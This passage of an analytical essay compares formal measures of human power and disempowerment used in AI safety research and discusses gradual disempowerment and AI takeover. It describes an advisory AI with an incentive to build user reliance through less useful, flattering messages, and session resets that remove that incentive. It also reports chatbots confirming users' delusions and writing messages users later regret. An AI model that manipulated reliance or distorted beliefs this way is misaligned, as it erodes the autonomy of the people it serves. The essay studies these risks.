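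The measure allows for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is more likely to pick the item they want than any other item, but makes more mistakes as the menu grows. With one plausible setting for their accuracy, they have about 1.1 bits of individual power when the menu has six items, but only about 0.65 when it has twenty. An AI system that maximised empowerment would still keep adding items.

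Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how often these differences matter in simulated random environments. Empowerment, individual power and a related score were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

Population power depends strongly on how individual power is distributed. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each have a population power of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other none, population power falls to about −0.09 bits, although individual power still totals 4 bits.

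This step rests on axiom (P0), which reads "Individualism: P(s) depends only on" the individual powers of the people in the population. Heitzig and Potham adopt individualism as a first principle, along with aggregation and a focus on goals, without arguing for it. They mention in a footnote that one could instead start from what groups can attain collectively.

This measure assigns power only to people, and it doesn't require anyone to have power over them. An AI system acts in the model and can be a source of people's power, but it has no score of its own. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries only it can understand.

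Calculating a person's capability requires a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham suppose that people act partly from habit and partly by choosing imperfectly among their options. Social norms affect both their habits and what they expect others to do. A norm can therefore raise people's capabilities by helping them coordinate, as the norm of giving up seats does. But the norm is one of the model's assumptions about people, as are the goals they might have.

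### What a person can guarantee

Unlike the others, Oberman's measure compares what a person wants with the worst that somebody else could do. Some writers on AI safety had thought that an AI system that can only give advice, which researchers call an oracle, would be safe because people are free to ignore it. Oberman objects that this is true of a single exchange but may not be of a long relationship. A driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions may be following them turn by turn a year later, and may no longer be able to find the way alone.

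The model represents reliance by a number ε between 0 and 1. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, two flattering messages raise reliance from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19.

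The person's *guaranteed value* is the best result they can secure whatever the oracle says:

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

The person chooses π, a way of acting when they are not following the advice, and the oracle chooses its messages, σ. V measures how well things turn out by a given standard of what the person wants. Oberman defines the person's power as the family of guaranteed values, one for each possible standard. This avoids assuming a particular spread of goals, as critics found POWER does, but we can no longer always say who has more power. A housebound rich person and a poor person who can travel may each be able to secure things the other cannot.

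In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Alone, they always do the hard task. If their reliance on an oracle is 0.19, the oracle can make them do the easy task in 19 per cent of rounds by recommending it, so their guaranteed value is 0.81 per round.

Oberman presents the worst case as a way to quantify Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. Suppose the oracle is kind and always recommends the hard task. The person achieves the full value of 1 in every round, but their guaranteed value is still 0.81, because they could not fully resist if the oracle changed its advice. They are like Pettit's employee who can speak freely only because the employer permits it. The match is not exact, because Pettit thinks dominators must know about their power, while Oberman's formula needs only a set of messages the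 oracle could send. The formula would therefore give the same result for a program that knew nothing about its influence.

Oberman also proves that if the oracle can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, relying on it more never raises any of the person's guaranteed values.

In this model, the oracle's own power is how far it can move events from the course they would have taken without it. Oberman compares this to Dahl's formula, with the person's default behaviour corresponding to what B would otherwise do. This measure counts the oracle's ability to do damage as much as its ability to help.

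The oracle's incentive to build reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose that users reward it with approval and approve slightly more of its answers as they come to rely on it. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less useful, and raises it by 0.01 in each later round. Later approval is discounted by 5 per cent a round. In a session of fifteen rounds, after which the system keeps no record of the user and reliance returns to zero, sending one such message in the first round adds about 0.097 in later approval in total, which is less than the initial loss, so the oracle does better not to send it. In a session of sixteen rounds the message adds about 0.102, so the oracle's best strategy is to send it.

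The exact numbers depend on Oberman's chosen costs and rates, and the sixteenth round makes only a tiny difference, because the oracle sends only one such message and reliance reaches 1 per cent. But without resets, the same oracle would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice nearly half the time, even though each message would look harmless on its own. Oberman concludes that short sessions can remove the oracle's incentive, while a fixed cap on reliance limits how much guaranteed value the person loses. Neither measure undoes harm the oracle has already caused.

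The model treats the person's wants as fixed, so it does not cover the power to shape desires, which concerned Lukes. It also treats the person's unaided skill as constant, although Oberman notes that skill declines with disuse.

### Where the measures put social structure

| | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Oberman's guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who can hold power** | Anything with actions and sensors | Anything that can act on a reward function | Individual people | The person advised; the oracle has a different kind of power |
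| **Is a counterparty required?** | No | No | No | Yes, an oracle, though it makes no difference when reliance is zero |
| **What is taken as fixed** | Available actions and other people's responses | The same, and the spread of goals | Available actions, possible goals and how people behave when they pursue them | Available actions, unaided skill and, at each measurement, the level of reliance |
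| **Where social structure sits** | Transition probabilities | Transition probabilities | Transition probabilities and the model of human behaviour | Transition probabilities for what the person does unaided |
| **Individualism assumed** | None of the three | None of the three | Normative | Normative |

A modeller can represent a law against farming the bank's land by deleting "farm" from the tenant's actions, or by keeping it and giving it a high probability of leading to jail. Either way, the law affects how much power the tenant has and can be the source of a loss. But the law cannot hold power in these models, because it has no actions, goals or messages to choose. The models therefore assume Lazar's premise, whether or not the researchers who use them have considered his argument.

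None of the measures requires *methodological* individualism. Transition probabilities may come from a study of lenders' motives, or equally from eviction statistics that nobody has explained through individuals. Heitzig and Potham come closest to requiring it, since the people they model act on goals, habits and expectations within a situation, much as in Coleman's diagram. But their axioms don't require the situation itself to be explained through individuals.

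The measures don't require *ontological* individualism either. A state can include tractors, spoiled milk and a company's assets, so Epstein's objections don't apply to them. Axiom (P0) implies that individual powers fix the power of the population, but this isn't an ontological thesis, because those individual powers already depend on laws, equipment and other people's conduct. The axiom is a version of *normative* individualism, because it is about what an AI system should care about when it compares futures. Oberman's measure is normative in a similar way, because it measures a loss against what the person wanted at the start. Empowerment and POWER involve a normative judgement only when somebody uses them to set an AI system's aims, for example by telling an assistant to maximise one user's empowerment.

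In all four measures, the modeller must first decide whom to include as an agent. When the tenant asks the bank for another season, the bank has 1 bit of empowerment if it can choose whether to agree and its choice settles the matter. If the modeller replaces that choice with a probability of 0.3, the bank has no power, although nothing about the bank has changed.

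## Whether the measures can register a loss of power that no one takes

The formal measures assign power only to agents, so one could object that they exclude *agentless disempowerment* by definition. In agentless disempowerment, people lose power, but no agent intends the loss, directs it or gains power from it. Excluding it would be a serious fault in tools meant for AI safety, because some researchers expect people to lose influence this way as AI spreads.

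A measure that attributes power only to agents can still register a loss that no agent caused. Markets and floods hold no power on this view, but a modeller can score a person's power before and after a market or a flood changes what that person can do. The objection that such a measure must miss these losses confuses the person who loses power with whatever causes the loss.

### Eight livelihoods

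Suppose a woman can be certain of getting whichever of eight livelihoods she chooses. A year later, six of the eight have disappeared. This might have happened in any of three ways:

- An official forbade them.
- A flood destroyed the boats, fields and workshops they depended on.
- Many firms automated the work, each deciding independently.

The table gives her scores, ignoring delay and discounting.

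| | Eight livelihoods | Two livelihoods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 8/9 | 2/3 |

Her scores fall by the same amount in all three cases. Oberman's guaranteed values also fall if she most wanted one of the six lost livelihoods, but stay the same if she most wanted one of the two that remain. The modeller has to know that the livelihoods are gone, but nobody has to be responsible for the loss. The measures therefore register the loss, though her scores do not show where it came from.

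### Does somebody have to gain what she loses?

The charge would succeed if people could lose power only when some other agent gained it. None of the measures includes this premise, but it is easy to assume because we speak of power as something transferred from one holder to another. For example, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes but "actual power has migrated to optimization processes". The paper's argument does not depend on this migration. It predicts that public outrage will make deliberation look inefficient, so institutions will delegate more decisions to AI. People will then lose the ability to judge those decisions and, eventually, to contest them. All of this could happen without anything gaining the power that people lost.

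In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines a related premise, that power has a "dual nature", so that one party's gain always means another's loss. Bales thinks this is true of domination, because a dominator must have someone to dominate, but not of *power to*. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, and so able to do more, while the patients also become able to do more. The charge needs the converse, that one party's loss always means another's gain. This also fails for *power to*, since a flood can destroy the woman's livelihoods without anyone gaining anything.

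Even the official who forbids the livelihoods need not gain power by doing so. If the official can allow or forbid them each year, and that choice always takes effect, the official has 1 bit of empowerment both before and during the ban. The woman has lost 2 bits, and nobody's score has risen.

A theorem that Jacob Stavrianos proved in 2021, in a project supervised by Alex Turner, shows when losses and gains do have to match. Stavrianos extended POWER to games, in which each player's reward depends on what the others do. A player's POWER is the best reward the player could expect, averaged over the player's possible goals, if everyone else kept playing as they do now. The theorem covers *constant-sum* games, where the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, however the game turns out:

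the sum of all players' POWER ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own play. This is because the best reward each player could expect is at least as high as the reward the player does expect, and the rewards they do expect add up to c.

In a guessing game, for example, one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which hand. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c is 1.

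1. The hider always uses the left hand and the guesser always says "left". The guesser wins every round, but the hider could win every round by switching hands. Each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2.
2. The hider starts to choose at random. The guesser can now expect to win only half the time, so the guesser's POWER falls to 1/2. The hider's POWER is still 1, because the guesser still always says "left". The total is 1.5.
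3. The guesser starts to choose at random too. The hider's POWER falls to 1/2 and the guesser's does not change. The total is 1, and the players are in equilibrium.

Each change lowers one player's POWER without raising the other's, even though the game is pure rivalry. The hider wins more often in step 2, but could already have won every round. Stavrianos explains the falling total by saying that when you play better, others lose the power to take advantage of your mistakes.

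One player's loss must match the others' gains only if the rewards add up to the same total before and after the change and the players are in equilibrium both times. Neither condition is likely to hold in the woman's case. Automation may increase what the economy produces, while a flood reduces it, and people and firms often make mistakes that keep them out of equilibrium. Stavrianos suspects that if all players had identical rewards, the opposite of pure rivalry, the total would equal the sum of the most that each could have.

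Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, explicitly drop the premise. Most writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. On this definition, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, people might flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence until the judges can no longer reliably establish what happened. The judges would then have lost control over something they care about, even though no AI system decides verdicts.

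Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires:

- The person or group must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of any system they use must have goals that fit together.

The court lacks capacity because it has more evidence than it can check. This account is still agent-centred, since only individuals, groups and other things that can set goals can have or lose control. An agent-centred theory can therefore accept that people may lose power without anyone taking it.

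### Comparing an assistant with a reference

Researchers often want to know how much of a loss a particular AI system caused, and for that they need a comparison. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study what happens to bystanders when an AI assistant helps somebody else. An assistant that books scarce meeting rooms for a manager, for example, may leave other staff with nowhere to meet. Yang and colleagues define a bystander's disempowerment as

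D = J(reference) − J(learned)

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting for less. The first term is for an assistant that follows some reference policy, and the second is for the assistant as trained. A positive D means that the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less influence. They use a simpler quantity than full empowerment, based on one given way of choosing actions instead of the most informative one.

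They tested this on grids of five squares by five, each containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander walked towards their own goals by planned routes, and received a new goal whenever they reached one. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others learned to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The reference assistant acted at random. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and counted how often the bystander ended up disempowered:

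| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27 to 96 per cent, but they do not show how large the losses were, because the definition counts any positive D. An assistant that was no worse for bystanders than a random one might still disempower them in about half the layouts, so the 96 per cent is much stronger evidence than most of the other figures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

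The assistants disempowered the bystander without intending to, and the bystander's empowerment was not part of what they learned to pursue. Some stood on the bystander's goal or made a narrow gap between boxes and stayed in it. One left a box in place that had trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. This counts as disempowerment only because the reference is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. It would not count if the reference assistant did nothing, because that assistant would leave the box there too. The choice of reference therefore determines whether failing to help someone counts as taking power from them, which philosophers dispute.

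Yang and colleagues also prove that D is positive when the assistant makes enough choices that help the user at the bystander's expense. Suppose that, on a count that gives later choices less weight, the trained assistant makes 10 more of these choices than the reference does. If the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits each time, the total loss is at least 2 bits. The bystander is then worse off overall if everything else the assistant does differently makes up for less than 2 bits. The result is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the loss depends on how often an assistant makes such choices as well as on whether the layout allows them.

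Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the user's reward.

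This method works less well for the firms that automated the woman's work. Suppose any firm that kept its human workers would lose its customers to automated rivals and close. If we compare one firm's actual policy with a reference policy of not automating, the woman has two livelihoods either way, so that firm took nothing from her. The same is true of every other firm, yet she has lost 2 bits. The same problem arises with Abizadeh's three assassins, none of whom was decisive.

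A modeller can solve this by changing all the firms' policies at once. If none of them had automated, the woman would still have eight livelihoods, so together they reduced her power by 2 bits. The formula allows this comparison without treating the firms as a group agent. But the modeller has to think of making it, and Yang and colleagues' definition concerns a single assistant.

### Gradual disempowerment

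Firms that must automate or close are central to the best-known argument that people could lose power to AI without anyone taking it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on human work and thought. People also have some deliberate influence through voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but this may matter less than that dependence. They cite Giddens for the idea that people influence such systems, which in turn shape people's future. They argue that if AI removes the need for people, people will lose much of this influence.

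Companies make things for people because people have money, and most people get that money by working. Labour income is about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to those that do not. People and firms will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, speeding up the change. Strikes will give workers less leverage because employers can replace them. People might stay rich through shares or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and some people would be unable to afford necessities.

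Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas spread from person to person. An ideology that destroyed its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to material, so ideas that harm people could spread through them without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts became training data for later AI models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

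Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have to treat them well enough to keep their cooperation. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less. Laws that AI systems write and interpret might also become too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge.

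Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a democratic state tries to correct what goes wrong in the economy, each remedy can shift the burden somewhere else. If a government supports people who can no longer earn a living, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to resist in any of the three areas.

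People could lose power without any AI system seeking it. Kulveit and colleagues say that the cause could be "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". But they also say that a state that supports its citizens gains economic leverage over them, and that people may hand a good deal of power to AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents the argument as a useful way to see how competition contributes to misaligned AI and to concentrations of power, and somebody or something gains power in both cases. A loss of power can therefore begin without anyone intending it and still leave some agent with power over the people who lost it.

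The argument is mostly a forecast, and its weakest step seems to be the inference that people who are no longer needed will be powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and democratic governments often try hard to please them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers and soldiers, so the example does not show what would happen once governments needed nobody.

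If the forecast is right, the measures might miss much of the loss, just as empowerment was higher for the machine with coloured lights than for the one that made drinks. Kulveit and colleagues think people with little influence might still have cheap entertainment, including virtual worlds full of AI characters. Suppose the woman loses six livelihoods and gains 30 such worlds. If the modeller counts each world as a separate outcome, she can now reach 32 outcomes, and her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 5. Her score on Heitzig and Potham's measure also rises if she might want any of the worlds. A poor list of outcomes or goals can therefore hide her loss, although the measures do not exclude it by definition.

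Kulveit and colleagues instead propose tracking the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws, among other things. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that statistics about AI use do not distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who use AI to write all their code, for example, may simply be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing users and trying formal measures such as POWER, but warns against making such measures an AI system's aim, because the system could give people a device that controls everything without telling them how to use it.

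Researchers also do not agree on what they are trying to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but does not settle how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. It also says that any such assessment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter.

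### Three ways to be disempowered

Bales's paper is about AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but its distinctions help to separate the losses in Kulveit and colleagues' argument:

- *Domination* means that someone has illegitimate power over you. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players without dominating them.
- *Incapacitation* means losing the ability to build a flourishing life, for example by getting food, shelter and friends.
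- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Only domination, by definition, requires another party to hold power. The woman who can no longer earn a living may be incapacitated whether the cause was an official, a flood or competition between firms. Bales notes that many AI systems with modest goals could together take so many resources that people cannot get what they need. They could also disenfranchise humanity without aiming to. Bales sets these cumulative effects aside because modelling them would require a separate paper.

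People can also lose influence over civilisation's future while keeping control of their own lives. Bales imagines people keeping control of most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well and have no master, but they would have no say over most of what civilisation became. A measure that counted only what people could do in their daily lives would show no loss.

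### What real conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, from Anthropic and academia, included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

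AI models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. Because a conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot has severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if it confirms their delusion that the government is following them. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

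Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018 per cent, people had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, often by sending a message the chatbot had written, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

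The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average. A company that trains its chatbot to please users in the short term may therefore reward the behaviour that disempowers them.

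The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over this period, but the researchers could not tell why. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

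This study is good evidence that chatbots sometimes distort people's beliefs and choices, but weak evidence about structural loss. It covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it cannot track changes in a person over months or in an economy over years. Its definition also concerns what happens to people within their circumstances. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be situationally empowered. If the woman with two livelihoods left understands her position and chooses between them by her own values, she is not situationally disempowered, although her empowerment has fallen from 3 bits to 1. They acknowledge that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more permanent and structural than situational disempowerment.

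They do suggest how one kind of loss might lead to the other. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI systems replace people altogether. If members of those teams often let AI make judgements that do not reflect the members' values, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting human values. The data on individual conversations cannot be used to test this, because they do not show which teams succeed or how their work affects other people.

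### Remediable causes and changed goals

The woman's score is the same whether she lost her livelihoods to an official, a flood or competition, so it does not show whether the constraint is social or whether people could remedy it. Under Hayward's test, the ban and the automation are matters of power if they affect people unequally and people could reverse them. The flood passes the test only if people could have prevented it, as Kegel argued they could have in New Orleans.

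A modeller can recover part of this information. Scoring several people shows whether a change affects them unequally, and rerunning the model with a different law shows whether that law would help. For example, if a subsidy for human workers would bring back four of the six livelihoods, the woman could reach six and her empowerment would rise from 1 bit to about 2.6. If she could get the ban lifted herself, a measure with a long enough time horizon would already count the forbidden livelihoods as reachable. But the modeller cannot tell from the score whether a constraint is social or whose duty it is to remove it.

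Changes in what people want are harder to deal with. Suppose that ten years later the woman wants only the two livelihoods that remain, and can no longer imagine wanting the others. If the modeller uses her old list of possible goals, her individual power has fallen from 3 bits to 1. If the modeller uses her new list, her power was 1 bit at the start as well, so the measure shows no loss. Her empowerment and POWER stay the same, since neither depends on what she actually wants. Her scores would be the same whether she changed her mind after careful thought or because a firm had spent the decade persuading her.

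Oberman's index of disempowerment compares what a person could have achieved alone at the start with what they achieve under an oracle's influence, judging both by the person's original goals. Oberman points out that a change in the goals themselves differs from a loss of ability, because the person can still act but now wants something different. Bales does not count it as disenfranchisement when AI systems influence civilisation by shaping what people believe and want, but thinks this raises similar issues.

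Keeping to someone's original goals forever would be a mistake too, since people often have good reasons to change them. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture both shapes and reflects our preferences, and that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom incomprehensible. A researcher therefore needs a way to tell a change of mind from manipulation. Sharma and colleagues attempt this with their idea of authentic values, and Chin and colleagues count the ability to set and change goals as part of control. Neither approach expresses the difference as a number that a modeller could add to the woman's score.

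### Measuring a loss without explaining its cause

Defenders of the measures can answer that a measure of loss need not also explain the loss. A country's death rate rises in a war, a famine or an epidemic. The rate includes deaths from all three but does not distinguish between them, so doctors who want to prevent deaths record the causes separately.

This is a good defence of empowerment, POWER and Heitzig and Potham's measure. It holds even when a measure guides an AI system's behaviour. The system needs to predict what will reduce people's power, but it uses its model of the world to do this, not the measure. If the model predicts that automation will cut the woman's score from 3 bits to 1, a system built to protect that score has as much reason to prevent this as to prevent a ban or a flood with the same effect.

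The defence does not cover measures defined in terms of a particular cause. Yang and colleagues' D shows how much influence a particular assistant took away. Oberman's index likewise compares life with an oracle to life without one, so a loss the person would have suffered anyway largely cancels out. These are reasonable ways to assess one AI system, but they can mislead anyone who wants to know how much power people have lost overall. A regulator who assessed the automating firms one at a time would find that none had disempowered the woman, and might wrongly conclude that she was as powerful as before.

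## What a total built from individual powers leaves out

Scoring each person's power separately can hide what people are able to do together, just as assessing firms separately can hide their joint conduct. Under Heitzig and Potham's axiom (P0), a population's power depends only on its members' individual powers, so joint abilities count only to the extent that they are reflected in someone's individual score.

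### A vote and a coin toss

Suppose a town has money for either a bridge or a school, and its residents choose by majority vote. The council then abolishes the vote and tosses a fair coin instead.

To score a resident, we need the probability of reaching each goal the resident might have. Suppose there are three goals: getting the bridge, getting the school, and one that already holds, such as having a home. Heitzig and Potham require at least one possible goal to hold in every state, which keeps individual power from falling below zero. We ignore delay, set the exponent ζ to 2, and assume that people vote for what they want. The measure averages over all the goals other people might have, so each other resident is equally likely to vote either way.

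With five voters, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A resident's vote decides the result if the other four split evenly. They do so in 6 of their 16 equally likely combinations, so the probability is 0.375.
2. When the vote is not decisive, the resident's side still wins half the time. The chance of getting the preferred project is therefore 0.375 + 0.625/2 = 0.6875, whichever project it is.
3. Squaring 0.6875 gives 0.4727, so the two projects contribute 0.9453. The goal that already holds contributes 1, making 1.9453.
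4. The resident's power is log₂ 1.9453, or about 0.96 bits.

After the change, each project has a probability of 0.5. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, and the resident's power is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits. The table shows the same calculation for a city of 1,000,001 voters.

| | Vote among 5 | Vote among 1,000,001 | Coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one vote decides | 0.375 | 0.0008 | 0 |
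| Chance of getting the preferred project | 0.6875 | 0.5004 | 0.5 |
| Sum over the three goals | 1.9453 | 1.5008 | 1.5 |
| Individual power in bits | 0.9600 | 0.5857 | 0.5850 |

Each resident of the town loses about 0.375 bits, while each resident of the city loses less than 0.001 bits. Since everyone in a place loses the same amount, population power (with ξ = 1) falls by that amount too. But both electorates have lost all control of the outcome. If every resident of the city wanted the school, the vote would have guaranteed it, whereas now they have only an even chance of getting it.

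Most of the individual score in the city reflects what Barry would call luck rather than control. A decree that the city will always build the bridge would even raise everybody's score to 1 bit, because the score rises with certainty even when nobody can affect the result.

### Why the loss nearly disappears

The loss nearly disappears because the measure averages out other people's goals before scoring anyone. It calculates how well each resident could get the school as if about half the city were voting for the bridge. No score reflects what would happen if all the residents wanted the school, and the population total uses only those scores.

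In this example the measure contains the same information as the much older Penrose–Banzhaf measure, proposed by Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965. The older measure defines a voter's power as the probability of casting a decisive vote when everyone else votes independently and at random. That probability is 0.375 for the town and 0.0008 for the city, as in the first row of the table. A resident's chance of success is one half plus half of that probability.

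Adding up the individual losses overstates the electorate's loss. The electorate made only one choice between two projects, and a group that could settle it for certain had one bit of choice. A million losses of 0.00077 bits add up to about 770 bits because the sum counts the same decision once for every resident.

No other way of combining the scores would work in every case either. Suppose the town of five considers two new procedures:

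- The clerk draws one ballot at random and follows it. A resident's own ballot comes up one time in five, and another resident's ballot agrees with it half the time, so the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6.
- The clerk follows the majority with probability 8/15 and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance of success is (8/15 × 0.6875) + (7/15 × 0.5), which is also 0.6.

Every resident has the same power under both procedures, about 0.78 bits, so axiom (P0) requires the population's power to be the same under both. But if all five residents want the school, they are certain to get it under the drawn ballot and have only about a 77 per cent chance under the other procedure. With 1,000,001 voters and a similar pair of procedures, a unanimous electorate would get what it wants 100 per cent of the time under the drawn ballot and about 50.06 per cent of the time under the other.

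### One voter in a million

An individualist can answer that the small figure for the city is correct. One voter among a million has very little influence over a majority vote, so a measure that showed a large loss for each voter would be misleading.

This defends the individual score well but does not support the inference to the electorate. The electorate controls the result even though hardly any single member affects it, because many combinations of votes would produce the same winner (a case of multiple realisation). As the number of voters grows, each individual's loss shrinks towards zero, while the electorate's loss remains complete.

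Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) deny even the first part of the answer in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*. They think a voter can help cause a result without being decisive, just as each of Abizadeh's three assassins helped push the car.

Their measure gives a decisive voter a score of 1 and a losing voter 0. Any other winning voter's score is the chance that their vote remains if winning votes are removed at random until there are just enough left to win. In the town, where three votes are enough, each winner scores 1 in a 3–2 result, 3/4 in a 4–1 result and 3/5 in a 5–0 result. The winners' scores always add up to 3, so each of the five residents averages 3/5, or 0.6. The same reasoning gives each voter in the city an average of 500,001/1,000,001, or just over 0.5. Once the coin replaces the vote, nobody can be decisive, and everyone scores 0.

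A total built from *these* scores would clearly show the city's loss, so the trouble comes partly from how Heitzig and Potham score individuals, not only from (P0). But a dictator scores 1 on Abizadeh and Vetta's measure, so each of a million voters would have about half a dictator's power. That seems far too much for someone whose change of mind would almost never alter the result. The score works better as a measure of how much a voter can expect to contribute to outcomes than of what a voter can change.

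### Having numbers on one's side

Abizadeh and Vetta's measure is part of a wider theory of the power people hold with others. Abizadeh distinguishes three ways of exercising this power: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. Residents might campaign together for the school, vote for a compromise because they expect others to, or vote as they wish and find that their votes add up. In *Partners and Patients*, Kolodny (2023) objects to other parts of Abizadeh's definition of social power but keeps the idea that people bring about outcomes with others' assistance.

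Abizadeh also thinks that individuals gain power from belonging to a group whose members tend to want the same things. If so, we could correct the individual scores by letting people's goals vary together. Suppose everyone in the city always agrees. Each resident can then count on getting their preferred project under majority rule, so the sum over the three goals is 3 and individual power is about 1.585 bits. The coin toss cuts each resident's power by one bit, to about 0.585.

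Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, give a strong reason not to do this. They imagine a man named Jones who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather, because it would have rained anyway. Similarly, a resident who votes for the school may be able to predict that the others will too, because the same circumstances have persuaded them all. That does not mean they would have voted for the bridge if this resident had.

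Ingham and Kolodny's main example is an electorate of 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote as blocs on white supremacy. The white bloc alone always decides the result, but no individual, white or black, could change it by voting differently. Abizadeh wants to say that each black voter has less power than each white voter, which would help explain what is unjust about being in a permanent minority. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, he argues that defenders of simple majority rule overlook this inequality.

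Ingham and Kolodny reply that Abizadeh's own scores do not support him once we hold other people's votes fixed. In their example of a five-person electorate, one voter can be outvoted three times in four and still have more expected influence than a voter who is usually in the majority, because the first voter is more often decisive. Their objection does not apply to the power of groups. They deny that each worker has the power to bring in a union with the others when a boss threatens to sack anyone who votes for it, but they do not deny that the workers have this power as a group.

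### Scoring coalitions

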